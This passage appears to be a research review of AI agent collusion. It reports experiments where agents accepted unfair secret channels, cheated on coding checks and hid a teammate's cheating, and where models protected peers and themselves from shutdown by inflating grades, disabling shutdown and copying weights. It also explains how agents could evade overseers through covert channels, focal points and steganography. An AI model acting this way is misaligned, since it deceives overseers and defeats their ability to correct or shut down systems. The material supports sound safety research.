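Agents were also rather bad at colluding. Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper," in which agents planned in their messages to collude but often didn't follow through. Kimi K2 agents did no better when the experimenters let the colluders choose first, even though better options were available to them. Telling a pair to deceive and manipulate the others increased its advantage less than telling it to maximize its joint reward. In some tests where colluders claimed authority or traded favors, they did worse because both went for the same task.

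In another task, agents ran hospital departments and one agent handed out supplies. The harm a coalition did depended heavily on its members' roles. Overall regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.04 to 0.09 when no agent was trying to do harm. Coalitions trying to sabotage the team's results raised it to between 0.16 and 0.30 if they included the supply agent. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer options and were less effective.

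### Will agents accept an unfair advantage?

Zeng and Rudzicz separated the choice to collude from the skill needed to do it. They offered agents a secret channel to a partner, or secret hints about strategy, and told them this would be unfair to the other players. An agent could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who could also refuse.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98 percent of the time, often while acknowledging that the offers were unfair. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always picked Claude as their partner for the hints, so hardly any of those alliances formed.

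When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same offers neutrally, both models that had refused them became willing to accept. Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints about half the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Zeng and Rudzicz count this as a failure because the tools still gave the pair a secret advantage. That seems a bit harsh, since an agent that doesn't know a private channel is unfair may see using it as ordinary teamwork. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused tools that were available to every player on equal terms, so its refusals don't necessarily show a sense of fairness.

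The other ten's willingness is harder to excuse because they had been told about the unfairness. In games with four of the smaller models, allies that received the tools coordinated against the other players and created lasting score gaps.

### How agents treat a cheating teammate

Ozer and colleagues tested what agents do when they discover that a teammate is misbehaving. They used 420 teams, each with three agents that ran on the same model and a fourth whose messages the researchers had written. Every agent had a small programming task with five automatic checks, one of which contradicted the instructions. For example, one task was to write a program that recognizes leap years, but a check wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. An agent could pass all five checks only by cheating, either by changing the checks or by writing in the expected wrong answer as a special case. To add pressure,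 the instructions said that the agent had already failed three times.

In some teams, the fourth agent announced that it had cheated and that everyone does it. In others, it said it had left the faulty check failing and explained why. In the rest, it said nothing. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated in each case.

| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
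|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3 | 45.0 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| All models | 62.9 | 55.7 | 66.2 |

The choice of model affected cheating far more than the teammate did, except with DeepSeek, whose agents were easily swayed toward or away from it. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its work as soon as the checks passed, so it never read the teammate's message. Among agents that cheated, 13.7 percent called it normal practice after hearing from a cheating teammate, compared with 3.4 percent when the teammate was silent. Some wrote that cheating was the team's norm, based on one member's message.

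This is peer influence, not collusion, because each agent had a different task and cheated on its own. Nobody in the chat agreed with the cheating teammate or offered to cover for it, and two Claude Opus agents urged it to confess. Ozer and colleagues also found no clear evidence that cheating spread among the three ordinary agents, though so few of them posted anything that the test was weak.

Most agents kept quiet about the cheating in their final reports as well. Of the 420 agents with a cheating teammate, about 126 reported it, and 108 of those ran on the two Claude models. About 6 percent of the agents on other models reported it. Telling agents that a human auditor read the chat made no reliable difference. But nobody had asked the agents to report a teammate, and some had never read the message, so their silence is weak evidence that they sided with the cheater.

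In a smaller experiment, agents openly resisted a teammate that distorted their data. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes eleven runs in which six agents, all on the same OpenAI model, studied computer-generated networks. In six of the runs, one agent had secret instructions that presented distortions of the data as scientific standards. When the others noticed a distortion, their first response was always to object. Some teams then refused to use the suspect data and handed in an incomplete study. In one run, the coordinator and the saboteur wrote competing programs to undo each other's changes.

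The team was easier to fool when the saboteur analyzed the data instead of producing it. When an auditor complained about an undocumented change, the saboteur documented it and the auditor approved the change. The saboteur did the most damage when it was the auditor, because that role gave it access to the other agents' code. Eleven runs with one model can't establish how often this happens, but they show that copies of a model don't automatically support each other when their instructions conflict.

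### Did the experimenters supply the motive?

The main objection to tests of collusion is that the experimenters provide most of what the agents need to collude. Nakamura and colleagues created the private channel and, in the prompted condition, told the pair to favor itself. In their hints for Liar's Bar, Zeng and Rudzicz told allies not to challenge each other. An agent that complies may simply be following instructions, in which case it resembles the agents under an attacker's orders more than a bloc with its own aims.

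The usual defense of giving agents a motive to collude is that it isolates their disposition to do so, without waiting for collusion to arise on its own. This is a good defense as long as the experimenters also test what happens without the motive, and those results are mixed. In Colosseum, the pair's average advantage was no longer detectable without the instruction to favor itself. When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped telling agents to maximize their points and survival, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 percent. The seven open-weight models that had accepted every offer still did so, but the games still kept score, so some motive remained.

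Many models seem to collude when given a reason and a way to do it, but there is little evidence so far that a private channel alone is enough. How often this happens outside tests depends on how often ordinary work provides both a reason and a way. Companies have an obvious incentive to tell pricing agents to maximize profit, which could give the agents a reason, and agents that work in teams already share messages and files, which could give them a way.

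The tests could also understate collusion, because models may behave better when they recognize a test. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make their tasks realistic but didn't measure whether the models noticed they were being tested. They also cite a 2026 incident at OpenAI as a case of agents coordinating through message boards to pursue something other than their main objective. Such incidents are rarer and less controlled than experiments, but they can show what agents do when no researcher has offered them a secret channel.

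## Why would copies of a model, or different models, take each other's side?

Most tests of collusion give agents a reason to team up. Outside a test, two agents might team up because they are working toward the same result, or because each expects the other to choose as it does. They might also be able to read each other's code, which would let them make promises they can't break. Or training may have left them with a habit of favoring other AI systems, even when they gain nothing by it.

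### When do copies want the same thing?

Suppose a parcel company runs two copies of a model, one at its north depot and one at its south depot. It has a spare van that could deliver 40 more parcels a day in the north or 60 more in the south. If both copies aim to get as many parcels as possible delivered across the city, the northern copy will let the south have the van. If each aims to raise the count at its own depot, they will compete for the van, even though their weights are identical. Their goals conflict because "my depot" refers to a different building for each copy.

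Now suppose the northern copy sends drivers out for longer than the company allows, which gets 30 more parcels delivered each day, and the southern copy notices. If the southern copy has the citywide goal, it has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting would mean 30 fewer deliveries a day across the city. If its goal covers only its own depot, it loses nothing by reporting, and it may gain if the company moves some vans south. A reward for reporting might also influence it, but would have little effect on a copy with only the citywide goal.

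A shared goal doesn't give a copy any reason to protect its partner for the partner's sake. If the company replaces the northern copy with another that delivers just as many parcels, the southern copy has no reason to object. The southern copy might even accept its own shutdown if that helped deliveries, which is one way to interpret the self-sacrifice among OpenAI's agents in 2026. A shared goal can also work in people's favor. If both copies cared most about keeping drivers safe, the southern one would report the long shifts.

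Sharing weights isn't enough to give agents a shared goal. The agents that resisted a saboteur in their research team all ran on the same model as the saboteur but had different instructions. Companies that give each copy a separate task may therefore get copies with separate goals. A goal that training has put into the weights is more worrying, because separate instructions might not override it and people might not know it was there.

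### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

Agents with conflicting goals may still cooperate. Suppose two copies review each other's work, and each must decide, without talking to the other, whether to cover for the other's mistakes or expose them. In the terms of game theory, covering is cooperating and exposing is defecting. The payoffs to one copy are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
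|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **It defects** | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so the textbook answer is that both will defect. That leaves them with 1 each instead of 3, but it is the good outcome for the people who want the mistakes found.

The textbook answer is less obvious when the players are near-duplicates. Let q be the probability that the twin chooses as I do. Then my expected payoffs are:

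cooperating: 3 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

defecting: 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, which is true when q is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. If q is 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 1.4.

People who reason like this follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the act I would be most glad to learn I had chosen. Causal decision theorists agree that my cooperating may be a sign that my twin is cooperating too, but they reject the theory because the twin is in another room and my choice has no effect on what the twin does. If p is the probability that the twin cooperates, and p stays the same whatever I choose, then cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always higher.

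The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is a form of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave behind the thousand dollars next to the box. Leaving the thousand is good evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Lewis took the causal side in both cases, which favors taking the thousand and defecting. Evidential theorists reply that twins who reason evidentially end up richer. Causal theorists answer that a defector whose twin also defects would have got even less by cooperating.

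In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation with an idea he called superrationality. He argued that players who know they are all equally rational should expect to reach the same answer, and should therefore pick the answer that is best if everyone picks it. He tried this on twenty acquaintances, using the same payoffs in dollars. Each person made one choice, which counted against all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, they would have earned $57 each.

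Copies of a model are much more alike than Hofstadter's acquaintances were, and closer to Lewis's twins. But q isn't necessarily close to 1, because copies read different instructions and files, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a copy knows that its model cooperates 80 percent of the time, with chance settling each case independently. Its own choice is then no evidence about what the other copy will do, so even an evidential reasoner would defect. Its choice is evidence only if it is unsure how often its model cooperates. If it thinks the rate is equally likely to be 95 percent or 5 percent, then q is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, and cooperating again looks like the better choice to an evidential reasoner.

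This kind of cooperation is hard for overseers to deal with because the copies don't need to share a goal or exchange messages that could be intercepted. But people can lower q by giving the two copies different information or having a different model do one of the reviews. It also isn't clear that models would reason this way about their copies when it mattered, and a model could cooperate with its copy out of habit, without any theory of decisions.

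### Programs that can read each other

Even a causal decision theorist can cooperate if players can inspect each other's code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

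The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two of these get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one of the programs makes both defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

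Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted programs that could cooperate despite such differences. Their approach uses mathematical proof. A program called FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It is hard to see how two FairBots could ever get started, since each seems to be waiting for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they cooperate:

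1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot."
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone can prove this from FairBot's code.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, holds that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true," it can also prove P.
4. So there is a proof of P. Both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

FairBot can't be exploited either. A sound proof system can't prove that a program cooperates when it defects, so a program that always defects gets 1 against FairBot instead of 3.

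Programs can also reach cooperation by simulating each other. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each keeps simulating the other until one of the simulations cooperates outright, which takes about 20 steps on average. Each earlier simulation then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects would meet cooperation only 5 percent of the time and earn an average payoff of 1.2.

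Current models don't meet the conditions for any of this. Companies keep the weights of many leading models secret, so an agent usually can't read the program it is dealing with. Even if it could, nobody knows how to prove from a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, what it will do in a new situation. An agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, its files and some random choices. And an agent would need to know that the code it read was the code actually running.

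Two agents could avoid some of these problems by handing a decision to a short program that both can read. Agents already write programs, so this requires no new ability, but they would still need a computer that both trust to run it. People usually control the computers, so for now people can refuse to run the program or at least see that it exists.

### Protecting other models from shutdown

The fourth reason, learned favoritism, has the best evidence. In 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models protect each other from being switched off, a behavior they call peer preservation. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes tests of seven models in scenarios set at a fictional company, OpenBrain. One agent, the critic, had to grade another agent's work or manage the files that held the other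 agent's weights. If the critic did its job faithfully, the company would shut the other agent down. Nobody told the critic to prevent the shutdown, and it learned about its past dealings with the other agent from documents it came across.

All seven models protected the peer at significant rates. Critics inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, or copied its weights to another server. Some graded honestly only when they believed people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 percent of trials when it had got on well with the peer, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 percent. Critics protected even peers they had worked with badly, though much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, calling the shutdown unethical, refusing to carry it out and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An overseer can at least respond to an open refusal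 or reassign the task.

Other researchers repeated the tests on five of the models. They again found that critics protected peers more when the two had a good history, but the rates were unstable. Their rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the Berkeley team also got different results when it reran that model. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash protected peers more often, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models tended to protect peers less. So a single rate like 99.7 percent isn't very reliable.

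The same replication added a comparison that the first study lacked, replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models in this test inflated the human's grades about as much as the AI's. If they were loyal to AI systems as such, they should have inflated the human's grades less.

A later study suggests that agents are more likely to protect agents they know. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a team from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford told groups of agents only to explore their environment. Across 17 models, agents sabotaged the shutdown of another agent in 38.3 percent of runs, compared with 8.4 percent in control runs. Sabotage was more common in larger groups and when the shutdown seemed more final, and less common when the agent they were supposed to shut down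 was a stranger. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) attributes the study to a team led by Hagendorff, a researcher in Stuttgart, and notes that the agents used emotional language and spoke of murder.

Forbidding interference reduced the sabotage, presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably, and giving the agent an unrelated task stopped it almost completely. The last result might be reassuring, since most agents in use have a task. But the sabotage increased again when the task itself triggered the shutdown. Grading a peer that will be shut down for a low grade is such a task, and people would give an AI overseer that kind of work.

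Models also seem to protect themselves more when a peer is present. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested how four models responded to shutdown decisions with and without a peer. GPT-4o protected itself 1 percent of the time without a peer and 43 percent with one, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 2 to 83 percent. The four models fell into three groups: some strategically overrode the decision, some refused on moral grounds, and some complied fully. Kahn reports that in the Berkeley tests, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31 percent of the time with a peer present and 1 percent without. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were gone, its peer would "lose its partner."

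### Is it loyalty?

That line could come from a novel, and some critics think the resemblance explains the behavior. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios, in *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), that models learn from human writing and that humans are protective by default. On this reading, a model that saves its partner is continuing a familiar kind of story. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute objected to describing the models in human terms and thinks it's more accurate to say that they are doing weird things. Others suspected that the models had detected that they were in a simulation. Potter replied that "peer preservation" described only the outcome and that the researchers never claimed the models had such a motive.

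Google DeepMind had found that models hardly ever schemed to save themselves once prompts stopped stressing how important their task was. That older finding doesn't work as an objection here. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language, and the Stuttgart agents had no task to finish.

In Fortune (2026), the Berkeley researchers suggest that the cause may be a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like AI solidarity. Aversion to harm fits the other results better, because it would also explain why models protected human employees and why they interfered less when shutdown looked routine and therefore less harmful. It doesn't fully explain why they did less for strangers, though people also do less for strangers. If aversion to harm is the cause, truthfully telling an agent that its peer's weights will be kept should help, but solidarity against people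 would need a different remedy.

For someone who relies on an AI overseer, the motive may not matter much at first, because a bad grade changed out of sympathy is just as wrong as one changed out of loyalty. But the motive affects what the overseer does later. An agent that dislikes harming anybody won't necessarily help its peer take power from people, since that could harm them.

Safety training may not remove peer protection. The replication measured it in a small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The total rate hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percent. Copying a peer's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, but behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 percent. This is only one small model, but testing only for copied weights would have overstated the training's success.

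### Do models favor their own work?

Companies also use models to grade answers, and these judges may prefer answers they wrote themselves. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's own answer will often be the better one. A study has to show that the judge favors its own answer more than the answer's quality justifies.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tests whether models favor their own answers to medical questions by having different models rank the same answer. If a model ranks its own answer first and a panel of other models ranks it third, the answer's quality can't explain the gap, though the model might know something the panel doesn't. Every judge in the study ranked its own answers higher than the panel did, even though the judges weren't told who wrote them.

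The bias shrank slightly, by about 8 percent, when judges could see the names. This looks more like a preference for a certain kind of answer than loyalty to its author. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) supports this interpretation, finding that the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's later training both influence the bias.

Names do matter in other settings, though. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that judges become biased in both directions when an answer is labeled as their own or as someone else's. When other researchers convinced one model that it was a different one, its preference shifted to match the identity they had given it. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models that were better at recognizing their own text also favored it more, and *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) built on that result to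 measure the same bias in hiring. So there may be two biases, one toward a familiar style and another toward anything labeled with the judge's name.

Some recent models seem only weakly biased toward work labeled with their own name or their company's. *Section 4b*, a digest of an Anthropic safety report, describes a test of whether Claude models rated transcripts more favorably when they believed Claude had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview the difference was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Anthropic was testing its own models, but independent work found something similar. In *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 didn't rate their own company's code more favorably.

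Hiding the author's name won't make an AI judge impartial, because a judge that ignores names may still prefer its own style. More exact grading instructions don't seem to help either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that removing the instructions altogether didn't weaken the bias, and it cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which the bias persisted with fully objective criteria.

### Different models, similar mistakes

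Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that using a different model as the judge helps less than people might hope, because models from different companies can resemble each other too.

They measured resemblance by how often two models give the same answers, after allowing for the agreement we would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

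Suppose two models each get 90 percent of a set of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81 percent and they would pick the same wrong option on about 0.3 percent, so they would agree on about 81.3 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 87 percent, their similarity is (0.87 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.3. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more than two unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum. Goel and colleagues' full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

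Even a modest similarity between two models can make one much worse at reviewing the other's work. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 percent of the questions, and both are wrong on 4 percent. The second model is then wrong on 40 percent of the questions the first gets wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would be wrong on only 10 percent of them.

Goel and colleagues had 9 models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Part of this is deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers right 71 percent of the time and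 a large Llama model's answers right 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 to 41 percent.

This could be a shared blind spot rather than favoritism, since a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark the false answer correct. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable, so the problem could get worse as people rely more on AI reviewers. The judges in their study are now old, and this trend may not have continued.

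*Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines favoritism within a family of models from one developer. Its judges never score their own answers, so any favoritism has to come from the family connection. The paper warns that a simple difference in scores can mix bias with real differences in quality. It also notes that Pombal and colleagues found judges preferred models of the same family even when working from explicit criteria. A company that wants an independent reviewer should therefore look at which mistakes two models share, as well as who developed each model.

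Similar models might also make similar choices, which would extend the twin's dilemma to models that aren't copies. Agreement on exam questions is weak evidence for this, because two models can both get a chemistry question wrong and still differ about whether to expose another agent.

### Are copies like kin?

Copies of a model might take each other's side for the same reason relatives do. Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, describes when an animal should help a relative. Van Schaik and colleagues applied it to male baboons. Copies have identical weights, so if the comparison with relatives holds, the rule implies that they should help each other as readily as identical twins would.

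Hamilton's rule works because of how genes spread. An animal that helps its sister raise more young leaves more copies of the genes they share, including any that made it helpful. An AI agent that helps another copy doesn't cause more copies to exist. A company decides how many copies to run, mostly based on how useful they are, and it may well withdraw a model whose copies cover for each other. Without something that makes helpful copies multiply, identical weights alone are no reason to expect helping to evolve.

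The rule also wrongly predicts whom a model will favor. In the replication, the Berkeley critics' willingness to protect colleagues extended to human employees, who share no weights with a model. Good past relations also made a difference, and relatedness doesn't account for them. Among animals, this would look more like friendship or reciprocity than kinship.

The comparison would fit better if developers trained copies together and rewarded them as a team. Training would then strengthen whatever raised the team's score, which could include helping another copy to one's own disadvantage or covering for its mistakes. Every copy would inherit these tendencies. This wouldn't be kin selection in Hamilton's sense, because developers choose what to reward and could also reward copies for reporting each other's mistakes.

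## Can AI agents coordinate without their overseers noticing?

Agents that would cover for each other may still need to agree on a plan, which they could do in four ways without their overseers noticing.

AI agents can coordinate openly where nobody reads their messages. Suppose a company's agents send each other 10,000 messages a day. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 28 hours to read one day's messages, so a plan written in plain English could go unnoticed for weeks. In 2026, some of OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorized.

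Agents can also communicate through anything that one can change and another can see, such as a shared file, even if people built it for another purpose. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described how hard it is to stop a program from leaking information this way. Postal censors once struck out the X's in love letters and reset the watches in parcels because they worried that these could carry hidden messages.

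A third way is steganography, hiding a message inside another that looks innocent. An overseer can read the whole text without noticing the hidden message.

Finally, agents can coordinate tacitly, without any messages. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Schelling called such a choice a focal point because it stands out enough that each person expects the other to pick it. Reading more of the agents' messages would expose open collusion, but it wouldn't reveal tacit coordination.

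### Why copies need few words or none

Schelling's students could rely only on what they had in common with a stranger. Copies of a model have identical weights, so whatever stands out to one will probably stand out to the others. If a model chooses option i with probability pᵢ, and two copies choose independently, they match with probability:

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If a model asked to name a number from 1 to 100 says 37 in 70 percent of cases, two copies of it will match at least 49 percent of the time. Two people picking at random would match 1 percent of the time. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 matched a copy of itself on an integer about half the time, which implies that its most common answer came up in 50 to 71 percent of cases.

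*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in games played only once. The copies couldn't communicate, but they knew the other player was the same model. The benchmark compares their scores with those from a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In most kinds of two-player game, several models beat the Nash score and came close to the best joint result. Having more options didn't clearly lower their scores, and larger models weren't reliably better. Models did far worse in team games, where most scored below the Nash baseline when they had three options.

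Some of the models also did badly when they had to choose differently from their copy. This makes sense because the habit that helps copies match also makes it harder for them to differ. If two copies each go left 90 percent of the time, they take different directions in only 18 percent of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), compared with 50 percent if each tossed a coin. So copies may find it easier to all keep quiet about a mistake than to split up a complicated job without talking.

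Different models can also find focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often coordinate as well as people or better, though they fail on questions that depend on subtle cultural context.

### The prisoners and the warden

The theory of hidden messages starts with *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984; presented in 1983). Simmons imagined two prisoners who want to plan an escape but can write to each other only through the warden. The warden reads everything and will punish them if he sees anything in code, so they have to discuss the escape in letters that look ordinary.

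Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, found room for a hidden message in the part of a letter that works like a seal, letting the receiver check who wrote it. His later paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that the prisoners can use some of the seal's bits for a hidden message if they accept weaker protection against forgery. With a 20-bit seal, a forger who guesses has about one chance in a million of succeeding. If the prisoners use 8 of those bits for their plans, the forger's chance rises to 1 in 4,096. The visible letter doesn't change, and under quite reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden message can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind the seal.

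The prisoners need to have agreed on a code before their arrest. AI agents might also have to agree on one in advance, but copies of the same model can sometimes work out the same code independently. Motwani and colleagues found that two copies of GPT-4 arrived at the same simple code about 56 percent of the time and the same complex code about 16 percent of the time.

### What can the warden detect?

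Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a problem in statistics. The warden sees a text and has to decide whether it came from someone writing innocently or from someone hiding a message. How well anyone can do this depends on how different the two kinds of text are, which Cachin measured by their relative entropy:

D = sum over all texts x of P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

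P(x) is the probability that an innocent writer produces text x, and Q(x) is the probability that a writer with a hidden message produces it. If P(x) and Q(x) are equal for every text, each logarithm is 0, so D is 0. Cachin called a system with D = 0 perfectly secure.

Suppose an overseer can see only whether an agent's status reports are short or long. Innocent agents write short ones half the time. If hiding messages has the side effect of making 60 percent of reports short, then:

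D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) = 0.029 bits

If innocent and guilty agents are equally common, the overseer's best policy is to accuse an agent whose report is short. This policy is right 55 percent of the time, only slightly better than guessing. The table shows how the overseer does when the side effect is absent or larger, and when the overseer sees 100 reports from the same agent instead of one.

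| Guilty agent's reports that are short | D per report | Right verdicts after 1 report | Right verdicts after 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.029 | 55% | 84% |
| 90% | 0.737 | 70% | over 99% |

The last column shows why an overseer should keep old records. Relative entropy adds up over independent reports, so a difference too small to notice in one report can become obvious over a hundred. An agent can avoid detection indefinitely only if D is exactly 0.

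Cachin's theory also limits what any watcher can detect. A watcher that never accuses an innocent agent must miss at least a fraction 2⁻ᴰ of the guilty ones. In the 60 percent case, it must miss at least 98 percent of them after one report and at least 13 percent after a hundred.

Real overseers have a harder task than those in the example, who know exactly how innocent agents write. In practice, agents' writing changes whenever they get a new task or a company updates the model. Messages with hidden content may also be rare. Suppose 100 messages in 100,000 have hidden content, and a monitor flags 90 percent of those but also 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 90 messages with hidden content and 999 without, so only about one flag in twelve will be correct.

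### How much can a message hide?

A writer can hide a message in a report only if they have some choice in what to write. Entropy measures how much choice there is. An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that is yes 99 percent of the time has 0.08 bits. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that a perfectly secure system can hide an amount of information that approaches the entropy of the innocent text.

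Language models choose their text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) estimates that typical messages between agents can hide several bits per token, so longer messages can hide more in total. At 3 bits per token, a 300-token message could hide 900 bits, or about 190 letters and spaces. That is enough for a short instruction, but it is a theoretical maximum, and current models may fall far short of it.

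Overseers can limit how much hidden information agents pass to each other by giving them fewer choices of what to say. An agent that must pick one of 16 standard replies can convey at most 4 bits with each, whatever code it uses. But the agent also can't explain a problem that none of the 16 replies covers.

Another defense is to reword agents' messages before delivering them. A censor once changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased, so the change had evidently spoiled a code. But rewording has to preserve the meaning, or it would interfere with the agents' work. Motwani and colleagues prove that some capacity for hidden communication can survive this kind of rewording, because agents often choose what to tell each other as well as how to phrase it.

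### What GPT-4 could do in 2024

Motwani and colleagues, whose paper introduced secret collusion as a research topic, tested six models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 did much better than the others, but when two copies tried to coordinate through hidden messages in front of an overseer, they succeeded without detection only about 26 percent of the time. GPT-4 couldn't carry out proper encryption unaided, but it could with a tool for running programs.

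In one case study, researchers gave a GPT-4 agent inside information about a company and told it not to reveal any. The agent refused to give a user advice based on the information until it and the user shared some knowledge that the overseer seemed to lack. Then it gave the advice in disguised form. The prohibition alone wasn't enough to stop the agent, but the researchers had more or less provided the means to get around it, so the case is little evidence of how often an agent would do this unprompted.

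They concluded that monitoring, together with ordinary security, would probably contain the models of that time. They were less confident about the future, because more capable models were better at hiding, and this ability seemed to be growing faster than equally capable overseers' ability to detect it. A forum post about the paper, *Secret Collusion*, argues that monitoring communications can't solve the problem alone in the long run.

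Training can also produce hidden communication that nobody asked for. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues showed in *Hidden in Plain Text* that this can happen when training rewards a result that hidden messages help to achieve.

### Newer models can hide messages but rarely thoughts

In 2025, language models' ability to hide information was still rudimentary. Karpov (2025), in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, found that models did this much better when given explicit guidance.

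A year later, *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested more models. It gave 34 of them a string of digits and a method for hiding it in an answer to an everyday question. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, hid eight separate one-digit numbers without error. It did worse with larger numbers and longer strings, and no model exactly reproduced a mixed string of 16 or more digits. A monitor running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not notice the hidden digits.

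Karpov then gave five models a harder task: working through a problem in hidden text while appearing to write about something else. No model succeeded more than 11 percent of the time on any type of problem, and the success rate was usually zero. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems when it could write meaningless filler before answering but failed them when it had to reason in secret, and there were no problems where secret reasoning succeeded and filler failed.

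Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, tested whether training would close this gap. A mid-sized Qwen model learned to hide messages almost perfectly within about a hundred rounds of training. After 760 rounds of training on hidden reasoning, it got only 69 percent of the steps right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models did better when they learned from worked examples, but hidden reasoning still took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as hidden messages, and some models never learned it for some tasks.

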